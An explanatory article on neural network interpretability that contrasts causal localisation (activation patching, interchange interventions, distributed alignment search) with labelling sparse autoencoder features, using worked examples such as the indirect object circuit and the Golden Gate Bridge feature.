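# Causal localisation and feature labels in neural network interpretability

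## Activations, interventions, features and labels

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Engineers choose a network's architecture, but training sets its numerical weights, and nobody specifies what any of them is for. Researchers who study a language model therefore have to work this out afterwards, and they make two kinds of claim. The first is that a behaviour depends on a particular part of the network, because changing the part changes the behaviour. Finding such parts by experiment is called causal localisation. The second is that a part of the network represents something, such as deception, medicine or the Golden Gate Bridge. A short, readable description of what a part represents is called a label. The two claims rest on different evidence, and either can be true while the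 other is false.

### How activations move through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. It uses the final list to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A higher logit makes a token more likely. An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer and one position in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an article for general readers, compares activations to neural activity in a brain, partly because both are hard to decode.

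The usual picture of how activations travel comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each position in the text has a running total, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one position to another, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each position separately. Both blocks take their input from the running total and add their output back into it:

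rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + attnᵢ + mlpᵢ

Here rᵢ is the total after layer i, and r₀ is the token's starting list of numbers. Since layers only add, an early layer's contribution stays available to every later layer unless some layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Space is still limited, because all the blocks share the same stream and a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

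An activation with n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. To measure how much of a direction an activation contains, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, the activation (3, 1) contains 3 of the direction (1, 0) and about 2.8 of the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). Much of the field works on the hypothesis that networks represent meaningful properties as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known example from word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

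The coordinate axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, because rotating the whole stream and the matrices that connect to it would give a model that behaves identically. The axes do matter inside an MLP block, which applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. These coordinates are the neurons, and they were the obvious place to look for meaning.

### Why single neurons looked hard to read

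Individual neurons turned out to be hard to interpret because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

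The leading explanation is superposition. A space of many dimensions can fit far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has axes, so a network can store more properties than it has neurons. This causes some interference, because when one property is present, others appear faintly present too, but it seldom does harm if each property is rare. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks that had to represent five properties in two dimensions. A network kept only the two most important properties when all were common, but began to store extra ones in directions that were not perpendicular when they were rare.

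Superposition may not fully explain why a single neuron responds to several unrelated contexts. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with one on/off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron switches on for one context only, the network predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it switches on for two contexts, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the network has no superposition.

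Work from 2026 is more favourable to neurons than earlier work was. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects, which is as compact as the explanations built from learned directions. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the MLP block's output, which mixes the neurons together, and that choice alone made the explanations about a hundred times larger. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that the texts that activate a neuron most strongly are about as coherent as those for a learned direction, but the texts across its wider range of activity fall into several unrelated groups.

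### Three ways to intervene

Intervening means changing an activation while the network runs and observing the effect on the output. Ablation removes a component or direction by setting it to zero or to its average over a set of texts. Steering adds or subtracts a direction to change the output in a chosen way. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, to see how much of the difference between the two outputs that activation accounts for.

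*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart and checks whether the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this layer by layer shows where the model handles the landmark. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, describes the experiment as three passes through the network, including an ordinary run of the Colosseum prompt for comparison.

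Patching is more selective than ablation. The activations on the Colosseum prompt also carry the facts that the text is English and that it concerns a location, and ablation can disrupt the output by destroying any of these. A patch from the Louvre prompt leaves them alone, because both prompts share them, while a patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would pick out the language instead. The result is always about the difference between the chosen prompts. (A stricter relative, the interchange intervention, swaps only the part of an activation thought to hold some variable and checks the output against a prediction.)

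### Sparse autoencoders and where labels come from

An intervention needs a target, and if neurons are unreliable units, researchers need some other way to pick directions out of a space with thousands of dimensions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a large dictionary of directions. In the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, it consists of two equations:

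a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The input x is an activation from the language model. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies σ, a function that sets low values to zero. The result, a, is a much longer list with one entry per feature, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂, a sum of the columns of W_dec, each weighted by its entry in a. Here, a feature is one entry of a together with its column, which is a direction in the model's activation space. The encoder determines when the feature is active and the column determines the direction it contributes to x̂, so *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator.

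Training adjusts the matrices to make a single quantity small. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, that quantity is the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where dᵢ is the decoder column of feature i. The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets the balance. The largest of their three SAEs had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals.

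That formula has no term that rewards interpretable features. Bricken and colleagues looked for a metric that would track interpretability during training and found none that satisfied them. The formula also doesn't include the language model's output. They point out that an SAE could therefore, in theory, pick up patterns in the text that have no bearing on what the network does, and that evidence about a feature's effects has to come from separate tests.

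A person or another language model then labels a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and writing a short description. Researchers can also intervene along the feature's direction and describe what happens. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists both methods. Most labels in large collections are based only on text that activates the feature.

### Four claims in one sentence

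A statement such as "this model has a deception feature in layer 20" can mean any of four things:

1. This place matters: changing the activation here changes some behaviour.
2. This feature responds to X: it is active when X is in the text.
3. This feature produces Y: raising or lowering it makes Y more or less likely in the output.
4. The label holds on inputs that nobody has tested.

Ablation or patching can show that a location in a network affects the model's behaviour without showing what that location represents. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If replacing the activations at one layer changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, this shows that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer holds *the* refusal mechanism.

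What a feature responds to is a matter of correlation, and a label tends to blur two parts of it: how often the labelled property is present when the feature is active, and how often the feature is active when the property is present. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13 per cent of their training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active, rising to 98 per cent at high activation, so an active feature was good evidence of Arabic. An inactive feature was weaker evidence that Arabic was absent, because the feature was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active instead. Someone who uses a feature to detect a property needs to know how often it misses that property, and Templeton and colleagues report that they had trouble measuring this for more abstract features.

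To learn how a feature affects a model's output, one has to intervene on it. Templeton and colleagues studied a feature that was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, on similar bugs in other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. "Code error" is a fair label for that pattern, but they noted that the pattern alone did not show that the feature had any effect on the model. They ran further experiments, and when they forced the feature to a high value on correct code, the model wrote out an error message for a bug that did not exist. The feature's effect matched its activations in this case, but the two can differ. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business competition and that promotes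 the concept of war when amplified. The feature seems to be for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither its activations nor its effect would suggest alone.

Most uses of a label depend on the claim about untested inputs, which has the least direct support. A label that predicts a feature's activity on new text has passed a real test, but usually only on text of the same general kind. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results cover only the range of prompts in the experiment. Beyond the tested inputs, researchers must either assume that the feature behaves the same way or run more tests.

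### A toy example

Suppose one layer of a small network holds two numbers, (h1, h2). On medical prompts they are (2, 2) and on everyday prompts (0, 0). Later layers compute the logit for a warning as 3·h1.

A researcher copies the whole layer's activations from a medical run into an everyday run. This raises the warning logit from 0 to 6, which is the entire difference in that logit between the two kinds of prompt. The researcher correctly concludes that the layer matters.

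Now suppose an SAE has returned h1 and h2 as two features. Whoever reads the texts that activate them will find medical text both times and write "medicine" twice. Better scoring on the same prompts cannot separate the two, since h1 and h2 agree on every one. Ablation can: on a medical prompt, setting h1 to zero costs the warning 6 points, and setting h2 to zero costs nothing. (The size depends on the method. With equal numbers of medical and everyday prompts the average of h1 is 1, and replacing h1 with its average costs only 3.)

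A test on text about chemical hazards shows that "medicine" is the wrong label for h1, the feature that triggers warnings. On this text the layer holds (2, 0), and the warning logit is again 6. Medical prompts alone could not have revealed the mistake, because h1 equals 2 on them whether it tracks medicine or danger in general. The label still fits h2, which copies h1 on medical prompts but has no effect on the warning logit. A developer who trusted the labels and deleted h1 to reduce medical warnings would also have removed the chemical ones.

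Patching can have a large effect in the expected direction and still mislead about how a network ordinarily produces its output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a toy network with three units. One drives the output, one has no connection to it, and one is connected but dormant. Patching along the diagonal between the disconnected unit and the dormant one changes the output exactly as much as patching the unit that drives it, because the patch activates a route that the network does not normally use.

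### Where to start

Researchers disagree about which of these kinds of evidence an explanation should be built on. Joshi and colleagues argue for starting from interventions and claiming only as much about meaning as the experiments support. Others, like Bricken and Templeton, start from large dictionaries of labelled features and use interventions to check them. More recently, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) have replaced the fixed dictionary with free text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, would judge any of these methods by whether it helps with a concrete task with measurable results.

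## The case for starting from interventions

Some interpretability researchers, including Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Zhengxuan Wu and Aaron Mueller, treat an explanation of a neural network as a hypothesis about cause and effect. For example, the claim that a network "carries the one" when it adds two numbers means that it stores a carry somewhere, and that changing the carry would change the sum by a known amount. Even a plausible explanation fails if researchers change what they take to be the carry and the sum does not change as predicted.

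Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that anyone with a network's weights can already account for every output, number by number. That account is complete in one sense, but it doesn't help anyone understand the network. A simpler one might, but simple accounts are easy to invent, and Geiger and colleagues want to rule out "just-so" stories with no connection to the model's internals. Experiments can do this unusually well in neural networks because researchers can measure and change any number inside one exactly, which nobody can do with every variable in a brain or an economy.

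Correlations are a poor substitute for these experiments. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared two ways of predicting how ablating a single SAE feature changes a model's output. One used a linear probe, which learns how closely each feature's activity correlates with the behaviour, and the other used gradients to estimate the effect of the ablation itself. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient estimate got the direction right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, while the probe did worse than chance, at 17 to 35 per cent.

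### Measuring the effect of a patch

The basic experiment is activation patching, which has three runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023) call them clean, corrupted and patched in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. If the clean prompt is "The Louvre is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", the patched run uses the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Louvre run.

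The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". To compare components, researchers put the result on a scale set by the first two runs:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The recovery is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75, so patching this one activation restores three quarters of the difference between the two runs. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour.

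Probabilities distort the comparison, although they are easier to read than logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Logits better suit the additive structure of the residual stream, and taking the difference between the two cities' logits cancels out anything that raises both equally. However, a patch that simply damages the model tends to lower its confidence in "Rome", which looks like recovery, so the two logits are worth checking separately.

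The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the key words for similar ones with adding random noise to the model's representation of them. When they looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while swapping words produced a much less pronounced one. They recommend swapping words because noise can put the network into states that ordinary text never produces.

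### Restoring a component and corrupting it

The experiment above restores a clean activation in a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Researchers can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary. The same component can pass one test and fail the other.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with an example in which a component C depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone doesn't recover it because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, restoring A is enough to recover the behaviour, and corrupting A doesn't break it because B still works. A researcher who only restores components will therefore miss those that work jointly, and one who only corrupts them will miss those that have a backup.

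Restoring one component can fully recover a model's output even when other components are also essential. In another of their examples, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and predicts "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean value recovers "Prize", but the head is still necessary because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution.

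### A worked case: the indirect object circuit

The best-known product of this approach is an explanation of how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that the model prefers the right name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They traced this to a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components that together produce the behaviour. It consists of 26 attention heads in seven groups. (Each attention block contains several heads, which work in parallel and each move information between positions.)

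"Interpretability in the Wild" starts at the output and works backwards with path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes what one component passes to a chosen target and leaves its other routes alone. The replacement activations come from the same sentences with the names replaced by three unrelated ones, so that no name is the right answer.

Patching three heads in the later layers caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads attend mostly to "Mary", which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers took the model's internal representation of a name and passed it through each head's weights, as if the head attended to nothing else. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They called these heads name movers. Two other heads,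 the negative name movers, make the model less likely to output the names they attend to.

Wang and colleagues then asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Using path patching, they found four earlier heads that influence this. Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so they named the four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. Further experiments separated two signals that these heads pass on, which name is repeated and where it first appeared, and showed that the position has the larger effect.

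The position signal comes from two groups of earlier heads. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", with the help of previous token heads, which record the preceding word at each position. Altering the position information in the output of the duplicate token and induction heads produced at least 88 per cent of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position produced less than 8 per cent of that drop.

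Wang and colleagues first located the heads, then inferred a function from their attention patterns, and then tested that function in a separate experiment. They tested some groups less thoroughly than others, and they list several checks on the duplicate token and induction heads that they did not have time to run.

Ablating all three name movers at once unexpectedly reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over their job. Eight of these heads make up the seventh group, the backup name movers. Anyone who had relied on that ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

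The circuit as a whole passed some tests and failed others. It kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference when every head outside it was set to its average. A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether performance falls equally. The circuit did well when the heads were chosen at random or by group. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original effect, so the explanation is incomplete.

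The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model rules out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, against 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John". Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit. Finding the circuit would also be hard to automate with ordinary patching, which picked out only one of the three name movers when Zhang and Nanda tried it on the same task.

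### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Wang and colleagues assigned functions to heads one group at a time. In causal abstraction, the researcher states the whole explanation in advance as a small program, then tests whether the network responds to interventions as the program does. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the test, called an interchange intervention, with addition. The base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47. In the program, the base has a carry of 1 and the source a carry of 0, so copying the source's carry into the base gives 32 instead of 42. The researcher then copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry from the network's source run into its base run. If the network also outputs 32, that is a piece of evidence for the explanation. The test is demanding because the network has to produce one particular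 wrong answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the two agree:

accuracy = (swaps where network and program give the same output) / (all swaps)

The difficulty is to know what to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how a wrong choice can sink a correct explanation. Their toy network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It computes

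h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. This works for all four inputs. The proposed program stores the first input, stores the second, and checks that both are 1.

Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying the first variable from the source turns the base into (1, 1), so the program outputs "true". In the network, the hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Copying the neuron h₁ from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), and the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false", so the program seems to be wrong.

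In fact the network does store both inputs, but at an angle of 20 degrees to its neurons. The first input lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34). Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues propose, swaps directions like this one. With one source input, the swap is

b* = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

The vectors b and s are the activations on the base and the source, and the rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors. Rb gives the component of b along each row, and Rs does the same for s. The formula replaces Rb with Rs and leaves the rest of b unchanged. In the toy network R has a single row, (0.94, 0.34), so Rb is 0 and Rs is 1. The result is b* = (−0.34 + 0.94, 0.94 + 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28), and the output is 0.08, or "true", which matches the program's prediction.

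There are 16 ways to choose a base and a source. Swapping the direction gives the predicted answer in all 16, and swapping the neuron gives it in 15. A slightly wrong choice of variable can therefore still give 94 per cent accuracy.

In a real network nobody knows the angle in advance, so DAS learns R. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts R until the swaps produce the outputs that the program predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis. With the original DAS, the researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version, Boundless DAS, which learns the number of directions as well.

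Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs true if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Under interventions, DAS matched the network to a program that first checks each pair with 100 per cent accuracy, while the best set of neurons from a brute-force search reached 60. A rival program that stores the identity of the first object also solves the task, but its match was around 50 per cent, no better than chance. Interventions could therefore distinguish two programs that always give the same outputs.

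In their second experiment, they trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Using DAS, they found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word entails the second". But this subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The model had stored the two words rather than the relation between them, so "entailment" would have been the wrong label despite the perfect score. They also ran DAS on an untrained network, which had no algorithm to find. Accuracy stayed at chance when the layer was small but rose when it was far larger than the input, because a large random network has many directions that happen to work.

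### How DAS compares with SAE features

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) compares DAS with other ways of choosing what to swap. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What the researcher swaps | Carry in two-digit addition | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Country of a city |
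|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 54 (65) | 77 (91) | 58 (64) |
| Selected coordinates | 47 (58) | 66 (73) | 53 (59) |
| Selected SAE features | 38 (55) | 58 (65) | 50 (57) |
| The whole activation | 35 (45) | 46 (68) | 47 (53) |

DAS does best on all three. SAE features do no better than the plain coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary. This is disappointing for a method meant to find more meaningful units, but the comparison was uneven. Mueller and colleagues used the program's predictions to select coordinates and SAE features, but only DAS could also use them to construct its directions. They therefore treat DAS as an upper target for unsupervised methods. The SAEs were also general-purpose ones released by other groups, not trained for these tasks.

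The carry results are weak for every method. On Gemma-2 2B they are at chance, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that linear directions cannot capture. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with Boundless DAS on four-digit problems. On held-out problems, swapping the supposed carry produced the predicted answer only 1.6 per cent of the time in one version of a model and 12.5 per cent in another. The method can evidently return a negative result, which counts in its favour, but the result is hard to interpret because the variable might be absent, in another layer or in another form.

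More flexible methods can score higher. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that two non-linear extensions of DAS raised average accuracy on the country of a city from 58 to 70 per cent, but the one tried on the carry brought no gain. They caution, citing an earlier proof by other researchers, that such methods can be expressive enough to find variables that are not in the model.

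SAE features initially lost to simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering. *Steering LLMs?* reports that they match one of the strong baselines, a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA, when a different method chooses the labels. Part of the earlier failure therefore came from the labels rather than the features.

### Potts on both camps

That reply to AxBench prompted Christopher Potts, a co-author of both AxBench and DAS, to write a rap song in June 2026 and annotate it line by line. The song has one verse against SAEs and one against causal methods. He argues that the pressure to keep few features active makes an SAE's reconstruction less accurate, and that many different dictionaries can fit the same activations. He also thinks the field adopted SAEs before there was much evidence that they worked.

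His criticisms of his own side are just as specific:

- Researchers seldom know where a variable is, so they try every layer and position, and the more places they try, the likelier they are to find a match by accident.
- In a large enough activation, a powerful method will find a subspace that tracks almost any target.
- Interchange interventions need carefully matched inputs. It is clear how to swap the inner sum between 2 × (3 + 5) and 3 × (2 + 1), but much less clear what to do with (1 + 2) × (3 + 5). Leaving out the awkward cases may favour the hypothesis.
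- The variables are human ones, and the network may work in some other way entirely.

Potts's main remedy for accidental matches is to test on new cases, because the structure that DAS finds in random networks does not carry over to them. He admits that this is impossible when a researcher has trained on every relevant example. He also grants that an intervention may open a pathway that no real input would use, and that it is hard to say whether that pathway matters.

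He ends up doubting that "causal" is a useful name for one camp. A probe, an SAE or a gradient-based attribution can all be the basis for an intervention, and he would rather ask what conclusions a method supports when used in a particular way. This seems right, and it narrows the disagreement. Both sides can accept that interventions should test an explanation and still disagree about where it should come from.

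### Must the researcher already know the variable?

DAS requires a researcher to propose an algorithm before looking for it in the activations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". The obvious objection is that researchers can only find algorithms they thought to propose.

Researchers do not always need to start with a complete hypothesis to use interventions. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by patching every head, and only then studied what those heads did. Researchers can also test several programs against one another, as Geiger and colleagues did on the equality task. Potts adds that training thousands of small supervised models takes less compute than training one large SAE. An SAE can also miss concepts that are present in the model, because its dictionary has a fixed size.

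These replies work best for tasks that people already understand. Researchers can easily write candidate programs for addition or for comparing pairs, but this is much harder for a behaviour that nobody expected or whose steps nobody can list. Patching every head still finds a location, but the researcher has to guess its function from the available clues, and a failed DAS search gives little indication of what to try next.

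## The case for starting from labelled features

Nobody knows in advance which concepts a language model uses, so some researchers use an unsupervised method, usually a sparse autoencoder, to find candidate units. They label these units, then test the labels by experiment.

Starting from labelled features can reveal variables that few people would have thought to search for. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It is active on "bar" when a program defines "bar" as addition, but not when the program defines it as multiplication. It is active even when "bar" only calls a second function that does the adding. When the researchers forced the feature on in code that involved no addition, the model treated the code as an addition.

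One dictionary can also serve many investigations, including ones nobody had in mind when it was trained. Because the label comes before the experiment, the experiment can contradict it.

Even a very large dictionary has gaps, though. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest SAE. They estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The model's activations may still represent a concept that lacks its own feature as a combination of other features, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state".

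### From activating texts to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the usual labelling procedure. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a language model and recorded where each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens that activated it and listed the activation strengths. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, then wrote a short label for what the passages had in common. They estimate that labelling a million features this way costs $200.

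The label depends on which passages the labelling model is given. If it is given only the passages with the strongest activity, it tends to write a concise, specific label that fits those passages but misses the weaker ones. If it is given passages from the whole range of activity, the label covers more but can become too broad to be informative. Some features also provide few or no passages to work from. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, about 30 per cent of the features in a layer were active no more than 200 times in the whole sample, and 15 per cent were never active. Passages of 32 tokens are also too short to reveal a feature that depends on a long stretch of text.

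### What the scores measure

A language model will write a fluent label for almost anything, so researchers need a way to find the bad ones. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring. A language model receives the label and a passage, but not the activations, and predicts how active the unit will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions s and the real activations a:

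ρ = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)² )

Here s̄ and ā are the averages. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are (0, 0, 8, 0, 2) and the predictions are (0, 0, 10, 0, 0). The correlation is 60 / √(48 × 80), or about 0.97, even though the predictions miss the weaker activation. Multiplying every prediction by ten would leave the score unchanged. The simulation score therefore measures how well a label predicts the pattern of activity from token to token, and large activations dominate it. Researchers usually calculate the score on a mixture of random passages and those with the strongest activity, which saves money but gives strong activity more weight than it has in ordinary text.

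The first results were poor. OpenAI released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but just over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more. Most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates and little causal effect.

Paulo and colleagues prefer to test whether a label predicts if a feature is active, rather than how strongly. A typical SAE feature is active in fewer than 0.01 per cent of contexts, so predicting when it is inactive seems to matter more than predicting its exact strength. In detection scoring, a language model reads the label and several whole passages and decides which of them activate the feature. This measures whether the label picks out the right kind of passage, without requiring the model to identify the token responsible.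 Fuzzing, a stricter related method, marks particular tokens in each passage and has the model judge whether the marks are in the right place. A label that names the right words but not the right context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to use both.

A detection score is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of passages. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, uses 14 passages for each feature: ten random ones, the two with the strongest activity, and two more sampled in proportion to their activity. The score is the share of correct judgements. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge who always answers "no" gets 10 out of 14 right, or 71 per cent, without reading the label.

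All these scores concern what a feature responds to. Paulo and colleagues also propose an intervention score, which measures whether a label describes the feature's effect on the output:

S = average of log p(label | text written under the intervention) − average of log p(label | ordinary text)

A second language model supplies the probabilities. If it gives the label "reputation" a probability of 0.02 after reading text from the steered model and 0.005 after reading ordinary text, the difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.39. The example comes from a feature in Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to write words associated with reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. A very strong intervention can score well just by making the model repeat one word, so scores can be compared fairly only between interventions that shift the model's predictions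 by the same amount.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues tried to show, for each feature they studied in detail, that the labelled concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. Their most famous example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

To test the first claim, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations by how well the text matched the label. The strong activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The feature was also, on average, the most active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. These are good tests of the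 label because none of that material was used to produce it.

To test the second claim, they held the feature at ten times its highest normal value while the model answered questions. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This result could easily have contradicted the label, because the label came from texts in which the feature was active, and the prompts in the experiment would not normally have activated it.

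However, ten times the maximum is far outside the range that occurs in normal use. The experiment shows that this direction can make the model talk about the bridge, but not how much the model relies on the direction when it mentions the bridge without intervention. The researchers also chose this feature and three others because they were easy to interpret. They used a fairer sample when they compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and found that labels predicted the features' activity significantly better than the neurons'.

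### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) combined SAE features with causal localisation methods to find out which features a model relies on in ordinary use. They looked for the small set of features behind a given behaviour, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The parents".

Ablating millions of features one at a time would cost too much, so they estimated each feature's contribution with a gradient. In its simplest form the estimate is

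attribution = Δv · ∂m/∂v

where Δv is the change in the feature's activity between two prompts, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and m is the difference between the logits of the two verbs. If the feature's activity is 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, and m rises by 0.5 for each unit of activity, the feature accounts for about 1 point of the logit difference. One gradient can mislead when the effect isn't proportional to the activity. A more careful version, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts.

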